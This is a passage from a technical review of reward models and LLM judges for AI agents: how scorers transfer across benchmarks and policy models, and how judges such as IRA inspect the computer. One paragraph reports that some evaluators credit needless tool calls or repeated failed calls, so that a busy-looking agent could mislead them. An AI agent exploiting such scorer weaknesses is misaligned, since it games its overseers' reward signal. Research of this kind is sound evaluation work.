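The specialised scorer's lead over larger models therefore comes from the benchmarks it trained on, especially BFCL, where it scored 86.4 percent and GPT-5 scored 44.1 percent. In one BFCL example, a model has to know that the file-copying tool cannot handle full file paths. Training can teach such rules, but they may not apply to other tools.

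Developers who have correct solutions for new tools can create some training data with little effort. Li and colleagues inserted mistakes into correct GTA and ToolTalk solutions and trained on the resulting pairs. Accuracy on GTA rose by more than 22 percent in relative terms, both with direct answers and with reinforcement learning. On ToolTalk, accuracy fell slightly with direct answers and rose very little with reinforcement learning. Artificial mistakes apparently have to resemble real ones, and Li and colleagues consider designing such mistakes an unsolved challenge.

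### From customer service to medicine

The widest transfers are between customer service, function calling and medical interviews. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested whether a scorer can make these transfers given a few examples from the new task. Its scorer, Precog-RM, compares a new attempt with attempts at the same task whose results are known.

A text encoder first turns each action and each observation into a list of 3,072 numbers that summarises its meaning. This encoder never changes. A small network then reads the whole sequence and condenses the attempt into a single point, given by 128 numbers. Precog-RM averages the points of the known successes and does the same for the known failures. If the new attempt lies at distance d₁ from the average success and d₂ from the average failure, then

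probability of success = e^(−d₁) ÷ (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

With distances of 1 and 2, for instance, the probability is 0.73. With equal distances it is 0.5.

The small network learns where to place attempts so that this comparison works. In each of 10,000 training rounds, a program picks a task, computes the averages from four successes and four failures, and has the network classify eight other attempts at the same task. It then adjusts the network to reduce its errors. After this training, the network can handle a new task without further training if someone supplies labelled attempts.

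Gill and colleagues used three benchmarks. In Tau2-Bench, an agent helps airline, retail and telecom customers. BFCL is the function-calling benchmark that also supplied pairs for *ToolPRMBench*. In AgentClinic, the agent interviews a simulated patient, can order tests and then gives a diagnosis. Three policy models made 50 attempts at each task, and the researchers held out a third of the tasks for testing. They kept tasks with both successes and failures and calculated AUROC separately for each, so identifying easy tasks could not improve a scorer's result.

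Precog-RM needs few examples when it has trained on the right benchmark. With one success and one failure from a new task, its average AUROC was 0.87 on Tau2-Bench, 0.84 on BFCL and 0.71 on AgentClinic. With eight of each, the averages rose to 0.93, 0.89 and 0.81.

The next table shows how results changed with the training benchmark. Every version received four labelled successes and four failures from each test task. The last row shows the same network with random weights.

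| Network's training data | Tau2-Bench | BFCL | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| BFCL | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| AgentClinic | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| The two other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

Whenever the test benchmark was absent from training, the trained network scored 0.013 to 0.066 lower than the untrained one. The scores were still above 0.5, so the scorers did better than chance. The text encoder already places similar actions near each other, the untrained network's random weights roughly preserve that arrangement, and the labelled attempts show which region corresponds to success. Training on another field disturbed the arrangement without adding anything useful for the new field.

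In a preliminary study with one random seed, Gill and colleagues trained on Tau2-Bench attempts and found that more training worsened results on the other two benchmarks. Average AUROC there fell from 0.740 without training to 0.716 after 800 rounds, 0.687 after 4,000 and 0.661 after 8,000. On held-out Tau2-Bench tasks, most of the improvement came in the first 800 rounds. A developer who checks only familiar benchmarks would miss the loss elsewhere.

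The network trained on all three benchmarks stayed within 0.015 of the specialist on each. A single scorer can therefore cover quite different fields with almost no loss of accuracy if its training data include them. This is useful, but it is a weaker property than transfer to fields missing from the training data.

Precog-RM needs labelled attempts at the same task, including failed ones, which rules out many ordinary uses. Someone who asks an agent to buy sandals, for example, has no such attempts. They are plentiful in reinforcement learning, where a model tries each task many times and the environment scores the results. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM during this kind of training to stop attempts early once it predicted the outcome with high confidence. One setting saved 47.3 percent of the training computation, and the trained agent succeeded on 31.9 percent of test tasks, compared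 with 35.0 percent after normal training. The difference is within the spread between runs.

The cross-benchmark tests did not use Precog-RM to choose among finished attempts or to guide a search. Their results are therefore strong evidence about what the network learned, but only indirect evidence about how much the model would help or hurt a search.

### Desktops and code

Another way to handle varied interfaces is to give the scorer input that looks similar for every agent. The model in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) receives a sequence of screenshots, one taken after each action, but not the agent's reasoning or commands. It has 8 billion parameters and was 84.7 percent accurate at judging whether an attempt had fulfilled its instruction across Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android.

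The sources of its training data include all four systems, so this figure measures how well one model can cover several platforms, as with the Precog-RM network trained on three benchmarks. Testing transfer would require training without one system's data, such as all the macOS recordings. Screenshots remove differences in how agents phrase their actions, but they cannot show a scorer what an unfamiliar program's menus do.

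These studies don't show whether a scorer can handle unfamiliar software projects. None of them trains a scorer on attempts to fix code in some repositories and tests it on others, or trains it on one programming language and tests it on another. BFCL's file commands come closest, but the scorer that did well on them had trained on BFCL. AgentRM's flat result on CodeContests is for complete answers to programming problems, not for finding and fixing a fault in a large project. Scorers might transfer more easily in code than in other fields, because they can often see test output, and a failed test means much the same in any repository. Transfer might be harder where the tests are incomplete and the scorer has to understand the project.

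### Why do these results differ from AgentRM's?

The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Xia and colleagues compared AgentRM with a single greedy attempt that used no scorer, while Gill and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared trained scorers with untrained ones. A Precog-RM network trained only on medical interviews reaches 0.796 on customer service, and a search using it might well beat a single attempt. That would count as a success by the AgentRM measure, even though a network with random weights does better. In Xia and colleagues' first experiment, where the baseline was probably an untrained scorer, the average gain in other environments was a modest 4.1 points.

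Distance from the training data is the most natural explanation for the remaining differences, but the scorers also differ in method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of distance. The scorer for travel sites kept most of its gain, tool scorers had mixed results, and Precog-RM lost accuracy between fields. When Gill and colleagues changed only the training benchmark, the results did not follow any obvious measure of similarity. Tau2-Bench and BFCL both involve calls to software functions, yet training on medical interviews hurt results on each of them less than training on the other did. Perhaps the interviews changed the network less because their outcomes are harder to predict from the record.

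Size could matter too, because a large model may have more general knowledge that survives specialised training. AgentRM fine-tunes a language model with 8 billion parameters, whereas the trainable part of Precog-RM has only about 0.8 million, judging by its published dimensions. But the evidence is inconsistent. Web-Shepherd's larger version was much better than the smaller one on WebArena and only slightly better on Mind2Web's new tasks, but the two versions also start from different generations of Qwen. In Precog-RM's preliminary study, going from one layer to four lowered the average AUROC on other benchmarks from 0.716 to 0.659. The network that carried over to Google Flights has only 11 million parameters.

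It is also unclear how much the form of the scorer's input matters. AgentRM reads the text of an attempt, while Precog-RM and the travel-site scorer use numerical summaries that may lose decisive details, such as a single wrong digit. None of these studies compares the two on the same data. Kim and colleagues compared text alone with text plus screenshots in their 3B scorer. Adding screenshots lowered the share of correct tasks from 47.1 to 37.2 percent on Mind2Web's new domains and raised it from 60 to 65 percent on WebArena, where the gain is probably a single task.

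Of the possible explanations, the training method has the most direct test so far. When Li and colleagues added reinforcement learning but kept the same pairs and original language model, the effect on unseen tools went from a clear loss to a clear gain. The training method cannot explain AgentRM's results, however, because AgentRM also learned from fixed labels and still helped in some unfamiliar environments. This may be because its labels are graded estimates of the final result, and a model can probably learn more about progress from them than from a choice between two actions.

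Another possible explanation is the amount of data. AgentRM's full training set has 353,000 states, while the tool scorers were trained on 542 pairs, and a model with 4 billion parameters could easily memorise the quirks of so few examples. Xia and colleagues did obtain more than half of AgentRM's overall gain with about 4,000 states, but most of the tasks used to measure that gain came from AgentRM's training environments.

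## Does a reward model trained on one agent work for another?

Developers change agents as better language models appear, and training a new reward model each time would take a lot of computation. But a new agent can make the old reward model's scores wrong even if the task stays the same, because the values that many reward models learn depend on how well one particular policy model continues the task.

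A reward model trained on one agent's attempts can mislead another agent. Suppose an agent has to rename 300 files. In state A it has opened a command line, where it can write a short script. In state B it has opened a file manager, where it can rename the files with many clicks. A weak agent succeeds 20 percent of the time from A and 50 percent from B, while a strong agent succeeds 90 percent of the time from A and 60 percent from B. Even a perfect reward model trained on the weak agent's attempts would give A 0.2 and B 0.5, so a search that keeps only the higher-scoring state would continue from B. That helps the weak agent but cuts the strong agent's chance of success from 90 to 60 percent. A reward model trained on the strong agent would score A higher, and using it to guide the weak agent would cut that agent's chance from 50 to 20 percent.

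The search picks the worse state because the two agents rank A and B differently. If the strong agent instead succeeded 70 percent of the time from A and 95 percent from B, the weak agent's values would be far too low for it, but the search would still pick B.

Finished attempts don't have this problem, because no agent has to continue from them. The correct score is the result, whichever agent made the attempt, so a transferred scorer has an easier task in best-of-N than in beam search. It can still score an unfamiliar agent's attempts incorrectly, because wording alone can change a score, as in the sandals example.

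### AgentRM with five other agents

Xia and colleagues used AgentRM to choose among attempts by five policy models that had supplied none of its training data. Three are smaller or larger LLaMA models. The fourth, AgentGen, is a version of LLaMA-3-8B that other researchers fine-tuned on synthetic tasks. The fifth, Qwen2.5-14B, is the only one outside the LLaMA family.

The table includes LLaMA-3-8B from the main experiment for comparison. The first two columns of numbers are published averages over the nine environments. The other columns show gains weighted by the number of test tasks in each environment, again using 20 tasks for ToolOperation.

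| Policy model | One greedy attempt | Gain with best-of-5 | Held-in gain | Held-out gain | Held-out gain without BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.3 | +2.9 | +3.6 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.7 | +6.8 | +5.5 | +7.0 | +5.2 |
| AgentGen | 38.6 | +5.9 | +6.5 | +4.9 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 | +7.2 | +9.4 | +4.1 | −4.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 52.7 | +8.8 | +7.8 | +10.3 | +5.4 |
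| LLaMA-3-70B | 62.4 | +12.6 | +16.2 | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Every agent improved overall, so AgentRM does not depend on the exact model that produced its training data. But two of the published gains are probably too high. The individual results for LLaMA-3.2-3B average to a gain of 6.1 points, not 6.8. For AgentGen, the paper gives two different single-attempt scores on ALFWorld, 29.1 in this experiment and 47.6 in the main comparison. Using the higher score reduces AgentGen's overall gain from 5.9 to 2.4 points.

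The held-out columns test both kinds of transfer at once, because both the agent and the environment are new. Most of the changes are small gains. The held-out environments other than BabyAI have 185 tasks in total, and a score of 50 on that many tasks has a standard error of 3.7 points.

Qwen's loss comes from ToolQuery, the look-up tools, where its score fell 31.7 points. That drop is too large to be chance on 60 tasks, since the standard error of the difference is at most about eight points if the two scores are independent. If Qwen's ToolQuery score had stayed the same, its held-out gain would have been 10.5 points, about the same as LLaMA-3-8B's.

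Xia and colleagues do not explain the fall. Qwen's sampled attempts may have been much worse than its greedy one, or AgentRM may have consistently picked the bad ones. The average score of the five attempts, which is not reported, would show which happened. AgentRM raised the ToolQuery scores of four of the five LLaMA-based agents and lowered the smallest agent's score by only 2.9 points, so neither the tools alone nor a new agent alone seems to cause such a failure. A developer who had tested AgentRM on these tools with LLaMA models would not have foreseen the fall with Qwen.

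All these results come from best-of-5, where the scorer only chooses among finished attempts. They therefore don't test the file-renaming problem, in which a scorer steers a strong agent towards states that suit a weak one. A beam search with LLaMA-3-70B would have tested it.

### Do stronger agents gain more?

Xia and colleagues describe their results as "weak-to-strong generalization", because experience from a weak agent improved stronger ones, and the stronger ones gained more. The overall gains do rise roughly with the agent's score, from 2.9 points for the weakest agent to 12.6 for the strongest.

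A scorer can add more to a stronger agent's success rate without judging its attempts any better, because the gain also depends on the candidates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every task and makes five independent attempts. With a 5 percent chance per attempt, at least one of the five succeeds on 23 percent of tasks, so a perfect scorer could add 18 percentage points. With a 30 percent chance, at least one succeeds on 83 percent of tasks, and a perfect scorer could add 53 points. An equally skilled scorer in both cases, one that achieved a quarter of the possible improvement, would add about 4 points for the first agent and 13 for the second.

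The overall pattern reversed on WebShop, where the two smallest models gained about 11 points, while LLaMA-3-70B gained 6.1 and LLaMA-3-8B gained 4.6. In the held-out environments, LLaMA-3-8B gained more than LLaMA-3-70B, but the order reverses without BabyAI.

The 70B model gained more from best-of-5 than the 8B model mainly because of SciWorld. The two models had similar scores there with a single attempt, 51.1 and 48.5, but best-of-5 added 27.7 points for the 70B model and 1.6 for the 8B model. SciWorld accounts for 3.3 of the 3.8 points by which their overall gains differ. The 8B model's sampled attempts were probably much worse than its greedy one, as the other scorers' results suggested. The 70B model may lose little when it samples at random, in which case AgentRM had better attempts to choose from.

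The larger model's single attempt may also have been unusually poor. Elsewhere in the paper, LLaMA-3-70B scores 77.1 on SciWorld, close to the 78.8 it reached with best-of-5 in this experiment. But the 77.1 apparently comes from the other version of the environment, which has different tasks and actions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A scorer trained on an 8B model's attempts did not limit a 70B model's performance, at least when the scorer was choosing among finished attempts. This is less surprising than the phrase "weak-to-strong" may suggest, because the weak agent supplied only the attempts. The results came from the environment, so they don't contain the weak agent's errors of judgement.

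### Actions proposed by another web agent

Biré and colleagues' scorer for live websites has the harder task, because it must predict where an action will lead before the agent takes it. In their main experiment, they trained a separate scorer for each policy model, using data gathered with that model. They then swapped the scorers between agents, partly to find out whether data from a large model could improve a small, cheap one. The table shows the success rates in percent.

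| How the agent chose its actions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 38.8 | 69.1 |
| Random pick of three proposals | 40.3 | 58.3 |
| Scorer trained on GPT-4.1's data | 43.1 | 69.5 |
| Scorer trained on the other Qwen model's data | 45.6 | 71.3 |
| Scorer trained on the agent's own data | 55.7 | 76.6 |

The exchanged scorers beat random picking in all four cases, so some of what they had learned applies across agents. But they were much worse than the agent's own scorer. For the 72B model, generating three proposals at every step and choosing among them with the scorer trained on GPT-4.1's data gained only 0.4 points over taking a single proposal. That is less than the margin of error, so the extra computation had no clear benefit.

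The losses were larger when a scorer trained on a strong agent's data guided a weak agent. For the 7B agent, its own scorer added 15.4 points over a random pick, while the 72B model's scorer added only 5.3. For the 72B agent, its own scorer added 18.3 points, and the 7B model's scorer added 13.0. Because an action's value depends on the policy that follows it, this pattern would arise if strong agents often succeed after an ambitious action that a weak agent cannot follow up. The strong agent's scorer would then give high scores to such actions, and the weak agent would take them and get stuck on the next page.

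Part of the asymmetry may arise because random picking lowers the 72B model's score so much that almost any trained scorer could recover some of the lost points. Rejecting an obviously pointless action, such as reloading a page that has already loaded, doesn't require any information about the agent.

The training sets also differ in how many failures they contain. GPT-4.1's data contain 9,060 attempts, of which 82.0 percent succeeded, leaving about 1,600 failures. The 72B model's data contain about 4,900 failures and the 7B model's about 7,800. A scorer trained on few failures may not recognise the ones that weaker agents run into. Still, the scorer trained on GPT-4.1's data beat random picking by 16.7 points when used on GPT-4.1 itself. To separate the effect of the agent from the effect of its data, Biré and colleagues would have to match the numbers of successes and failures across the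 sets.

Small changes to the same agent seem to matter much less. Biré and colleagues trained one scorer on data from a 7B agent that proposed three actions at a time, and another on data from the same model when it proposed five. They tested each scorer with three, five and eight proposals, and all six results fell between 52.1 and 55.7 percent. With five proposals, the scorer trained on three did slightly better than the one trained on five. These results hardly support their conclusion that a scorer works best with the number of proposals it was trained on.

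Two earlier results are more favourable. Zhai and colleagues' action scorers also worked for other policy models within the same task, and Chen and colleagues' scorer for finished attempts did almost as well when a much smaller model had written its training pairs. The second result fits the idea that scorers of finished attempts transfer more easily, because the label depends on what happened in the attempt and not on which agent might continue it.

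### Training on more than one agent

A reward model trained on a single agent may learn that agent's habits, and training on attempts by several agents should teach it to ignore them. Gill and colleagues tested this with Precog-RM, which compares an attempt with known successes and failures at the same task. They used three policy models of different strength, with published success rates on the customer-service benchmark's telecom tasks of 78.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 41.5 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and 25.1 percent for GPT-5-mini.

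The table gives the average AUROC over customer service, function calling and medical interviews. All test tasks were new, but they came from benchmarks the scorer had trained on, so the main difference from training is the agent.

| Training attempts by | Tested on DeepSeek | Tested on Qwen3 | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
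| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| The two other models | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| All three models | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

The reward model's average AUROC on an agent absent from its training data was 0.795 after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two. It averaged about 0.86 on agents included in training, and the same network with random weights averages about 0.77. Training on one other agent therefore added very little, while training on two gave roughly three quarters of the benefit of training on the agent itself.

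This scorer transferred much better to new agents than to new benchmarks. When Gill and colleagues changed the benchmark, training made the scorer worse than the random network. In the preliminary run on customer service, 4,000 rounds of training on Qwen3's attempts lowered the average AUROC on the other benchmarks. The same training raised the average AUROC for the other two agents on customer service from 0.830 to 0.886.

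Gill and colleagues attribute the gain from training on a second agent's attempts entirely to the variety of agents, reasoning that all three agents attempted the same tasks. But they used an agent's attempts at a task only if it had at least eight successes and eight failures on that task, so the usable tasks differ between agents. In function calling, GPT-5-mini has 36 usable training tasks and DeepSeek has 93. Adding DeepSeek's attempts to GPT-5-mini's therefore also adds at least 57 tasks, which could account for part of the improvement.

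"Unseen" is also a weaker condition here than it is for AgentRM, because Precog-RM gets labelled examples from the new agent for each test task, while AgentRM gets none. These examples show what success looks like for that agent.

The early-stopping experiment, in which Gill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, was a harder case. In the setting that saved nearly half the computation, the first labelled examples for each task came from the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B. So at the start, neither the scorer's training data nor its examples came from the agent it was judging. Qwen3-8B still improved 78 percent as much as it did with normal training. Examples from another agent can evidently be good enough for a scorer to use this way, though the scorer added Qwen3-8B's own attempts to them as training went on.

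### Correcting for the mismatch

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, propose to treat the change of policy model as a separate source of error. For any unfinished attempt, they split the error of a score into two parts:

score − new agent's chance = (score − old agent's chance) + (old agent's chance − new agent's chance)

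In the file-renaming example, suppose a scorer trained on labels from the weak agent gives state A a score of 0.25. The true chance of success from that state is 0.20 for the weak agent and 0.90 for the strong one. If the scorer is used on the strong agent, its error is −0.65, which is the sum of 0.05 from imperfect training and −0.70 from the change of agent. More data from the weak agent could remove the first part but not the second.

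To show that the second part matters in practice, Qiao and colleagues trained a scorer to judge partial solutions to problems with images. They then had a weak 2-billion-parameter model continue from such partial solutions 16 times each. The scores were too high on average for a familiar kind of geometry problem, and by a larger margin for an unfamiliar benchmark.

BayesianPRM gives one language model several output layers, each of which predicts the chance of success. A small network weights these predictions by how reliable each one is likely to be for the current partial solution. It learns to do this from separate data that record how many continuations succeeded. A final step gives low predictions more influence by multiplying each weight by e^(−prediction/β), where β is a constant, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For example, if three predictions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with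 weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score before this step is 0.62. With β = 0.5, the weights become about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and the score drops to 0.58.

This final step uses no information about the new agent. It lowers a score when the three predictions disagree, so if all three were 0.8, the score would stay at 0.8 however weak the agent was. The step can reduce a general tendency to overestimate, but it can't account for one agent doing better from the command line and another from the file manager. Qiao and colleagues mention two earlier methods that adjust a scorer with an extra calibration set. A set from the new agent would supply the missing information, but this would require collecting new attempts for every agent.

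The correction also helps only when the scorer's labels came from a stronger agent than the one it guides. AgentRM's values came from an 8B model, so they are probably too low for many unfinished attempts by a 70B model, and lowering them further would not help.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method only on reasoning questions that combine text and images, many of them mathematical, and not on agents acting in an environment. With 16 candidate answers per question, BayesianPRM reached an average accuracy of 56.5 percent over four benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for an ordinary scorer and 54.3 for a majority vote. Removing the final step lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each benchmark, about as much as the results vary between training runs. For agents, the idea of splitting the error is currently more useful than the correction itself.

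### Frontier agents of 2026

None of these studies measures how well a transferred scorer guides a 2026 frontier agent. AgentRM's strongest policy model was LLaMA-3-70B, and the exchanged web scorers guided only the two Qwen2.5-VL models. The newest agents in the Precog-RM transfer test were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini.

Gill and colleagues included a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in a check of the medical interviews that involved no trained scorer. They took 200 interviews by each agent, removed the final diagnosis and had the same agent write it again ten times. GPT-5.6-Terra's ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in 95 percent of interviews, compared with 40 to 61 percent for the three older agents. In the other interviews, the diagnosis was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so no scorer could reliably predict the result from the interview. They calculate that even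 a perfect scorer could reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95 for the older agents, compared with 0.99 for GPT-5.6-Terra.

A stronger agent may therefore be easier to score, because what it has done so far better predicts its result. But a scorer also has less room to improve that agent's results. If an agent already succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts, choosing perfectly among them can add at most five percentage points, while choosing badly can lower the success rate by much more.

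## Can a general language model do the scoring without special training?

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or score attempts. Unlike a trained reward model, it might not have to generalize from a few environments to new ones, because its training text already covers shopping, spreadsheets, medicine and much else. It also doesn't require collecting attempts or retraining for each new environment or agent. A large model may also know facts that a small scorer lacks. For example, one task required Chen and colleagues' scorer to know how long dragonflies live.

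Earlier results are mixed. GPT-5 was more accurate than the best specially trained scorer on the unseen tools in *ToolPRMBench*, but Web-Shepherd beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on websites.

### An 8B judge in AgentRM's environments

Xia and colleagues included an LLM judge in their main comparison. They gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct the task and all five attempts in one prompt and had it return the number of the best one. They did not ask for separate scores because several attempts might tie, leaving no way to choose between them.

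The judge's picks averaged 52.1 over the nine environments, slightly below the 52.7 of a single greedy attempt and well below the trained scorer's 61.5. The table shows results for the six environments that were new to the trained scorer. The last two columns are for the pairwise test described earlier for PDDL.

| Environment | Judge's gain over greedy, best-of-5 | Trained scorer's gain | Judge's accuracy on pairs (%) | Trained scorer's accuracy on pairs (%) |
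|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | +6.2 | +18.5 | 65.7 | 77.0 |
| Jericho | −2.2 | +7.5 | 46.0 | 64.9 |
| PDDL | −14.8 | −4.4 | 70.7 | 65.4 |
| Maze | +20.0 | +28.0 | 65.8 | 94.7 |
| ToolQuery | +7.0 | +6.0 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| ToolOperation | +0.3 | +2.3 | 42.1 | 57.9 |

The judge gained an average of 2.2 points in these environments and the trained scorer gained 9.8, with each environment weighted by its published number of test tasks. Without BabyAI, the judge gained nothing and the trained scorer gained 5.1 points. Both started from LLaMA-3-8B, so the training apparently helped even in environments it did not cover. The judge's poor overall average is mostly due to SciWorld, where its picks scored 19.2 points below the greedy attempt, though the sampled attempts there were probably already poor.

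That explanation doesn't hold for the fine-tuned agent. Its five attempts were good enough for the trained scorer to raise its ALFWorld score from 71.6 to 94.8, but the judge's picks lowered the score from 71.6 to 64.9. The judge's picks also lowered the agent's scores by 0.9 points on WebShop and 4.3 points on SciWorld.

The judge did best on the look-up tools, where it beat the trained scorer on both measures. Xia and colleagues suggest that judges suit simpler tasks with fewer possible actions. It may also help that a look-up attempt ends in an answer, which a reader can check against the records the tools returned. The pairwise results are rough, since the two percentages for ToolOperation could come from as few as 19 pairs. The judge also saw both states at once, while the trained scorer rated each alone.

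These results all come from one small model from 2024. Five long attempts are a lot of text for it, and Xia and colleagues report that its input limit cut off more of the text as they added attempts.

### Stronger judges on pairs of attempts

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger judges. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of attempts at tasks that involve tools. Both attempts in a pair respond to the same user with the same tools. The evaluator must pick the better one, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, requests the agent should refuse, and requests for which no available tool helps.

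About 70 percent of the attempts are ordinary runs by various agents. The others contain inserted mistakes, such as sticking to a budget the user has since changed. In most categories, Wang and colleagues kept the two attempts close in length, so an evaluator couldn't succeed by preferring the longer one.

The study compared three kinds of evaluator. Scalar reward models score each attempt separately. Generative reward models are language models trained to compare answers, usually after writing out their reasoning. LLM judges make the same comparison without that training. The study gave the generative reward models and judges every pair in both orders, because such models may favour whichever attempt comes first.

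The table gives the percent accuracy of eight of the 21 evaluators. The average covers seven categories, including three planning categories that the table omits.

| Evaluator | Kind | Hard planning over several turns | Error recovery | Refusals | No useful tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | LLM judge | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
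| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | LLM judge | 60.2 | 68.7 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | LLM judge | 36.2 | 51.6 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Scalar | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the best judge and the best scalar model are practically tied. However, the scalar models are general-purpose and, unlike AgentRM, were not trained specifically on agents' attempts, so this comparison doesn't show how well a specialised scorer would do.

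A model's scores vary much more between categories than average scores vary between models. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than guessing on hard planning, while Qwen-Plus did well on planning but little better than guessing on refusals. A developer therefore can't pick a judge by its average, because the best judge for one kind of task may be useless for another. Even models that nobody trained as scorers can fail to transfer between tasks.

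Larger models are not always better judges. Qwen3-4B came within about a point of GPT-5 on average, while an 8B Llama model performed at chance. The judge in AgentRM may therefore have failed as much because of the particular model used as because of its size.

Language models also produced the labels in this benchmark. Three ratings from 1 to 5 determined each attempt's score, and a further comparison had to confirm the order of each pair. Two people compared 291 pairs and agreed well with each other, which indicates that most pairs have a clear answer but doesn't measure how often the labels matched it. The labelling models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, which are closely related to the two judges that lead on refusals and on requests without a useful tool. Similar tendencies may have raised those two judges' scores.

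Wang and colleagues also report that some evaluators rewarded unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer. Others gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, or for carrying out a plan after the user had changed the request. An agent that looks busy could mislead these evaluators in almost any environment.

Evaluators are also less accurate on long attempts, though which kind loses more accuracy depends on how one measures length. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Judges' accuracy fell the most, probably because they have to read both attempts together. But no single attempt in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens, even with the tool descriptions, so the group above 32,000 is probably small. When Wang and colleagues grouped the pairs by number of turns instead, the judges held up better than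 the scalar models, averaging 65.8 percent against 52.0 percent on attempts with more than 30 turns.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these accuracies matter in practice by having five of the evaluators choose among four attempts by Qwen3-32B on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Unlike most of the experiments so far, this one reports results for both random and oracle selection.

| How the attempt was chosen | BFCL score | Share of the possible gain over a random pick |
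|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 49.3 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 49.4 | 1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 52.1 | 23% |
| RRM-32B | 52.4 | 25% |
| Qwen-Max | 54.2 | 40% |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.1 | 48% |
| Oracle selection | 61.5 | 100% |

The two strong judges clearly did better than the two reward models, although their lead on the stored pairs was only two to four points. A strong judge can achieve nearly half of the possible improvement on a benchmark without special training for it, but a weak judge produces no improvement.

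### Judges that check the computer

A judge can also fail because the record of an attempt omits a fact needed to score it. Suppose an agent has to export a presentation to the desktop as an image called res.png. The last screenshot shows the presentation, which looks the same whether or not the file exists. Even a judge with more knowledge of presentation software would need to see the desktop folder to determine whether the file is there.

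Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, built a judge called IRA that can inspect the computer as the agent left it. A general vision-language model first uses the instruction and the first and last screenshots to list the conditions that a successful attempt must meet. It then checks the conditions one at a time, using each result to inform the next check. It can run system commands, inspect documents and spreadsheets, or click through menus. The score is the share of conditions that hold. A score above 0.8 counts as success, so with five or fewer conditions, all of them must hold.

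Shi and colleagues tested IRA on 321 attempts at Ubuntu desktop tasks, using a script written for each task to determine the true result. In 281 of the tasks, the evidence is in output files, settings or other places that a screenshot may not show. The table compares IRA with the same models judging from the two screenshots alone.

| Model | Accuracy, screenshots only (%) | Accuracy, IRA (%) | Tokens per task, screenshots only | Tokens per task, IRA (median / mean) |
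|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 86.9 | 3,050 | 14,900 / 59,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 85.4 | 3,110 | 23,800 / 120,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.8 | 85.0 | 2,980 | 25,900 / 139,100 |

With screenshots alone, GPT-5.5 did no better than a much smaller open model. All three models improved by 6 to 9 points when they had access to the computer, so missing evidence limited them more than a lack of knowledge or reasoning did.

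Exploring the screen was not enough on its own for every model. When Shi and colleagues let Qwen3.6 do this without a list of conditions or the other tools, it recognised far fewer of the successful attempts than it had from screenshots. They think it sometimes concluded that a task had failed because it had found no evidence of success. Even the full system can propose the wrong conditions, for example by reading an instruction too literally or leaving out the requirement that a setting survive a restart.

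IRA with GPT-5.5 accepted 126 attempts, of which 118 were real successes, and wrongly rejected 34 other successes. This would suit best-of-N, where missing a success does little harm as long as the system accepts another. But Shi and colleagues did not use IRA to choose among attempts. Doing so would require a saved copy of the computer for every attempt, and at GPT-5.5's mean token use, checking ten attempts would take about 600,000 tokens.

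A desktop agent trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 34.0 percent of test tasks when its rewards came from a scorer using Qwen3.6, compared with 34.9 percent when they came from hand-written scripts that test for success. A general model can therefore come close to replacing such scripts, which otherwise account for much of the work of training any scorer.

### Judging attempts before they happen

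IRA needs a finished attempt, which is a problem when attempts have lasting effects. For example, an agent can't cancel the same airline ticket in 16 different ways to compare the results. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the attempts instead.

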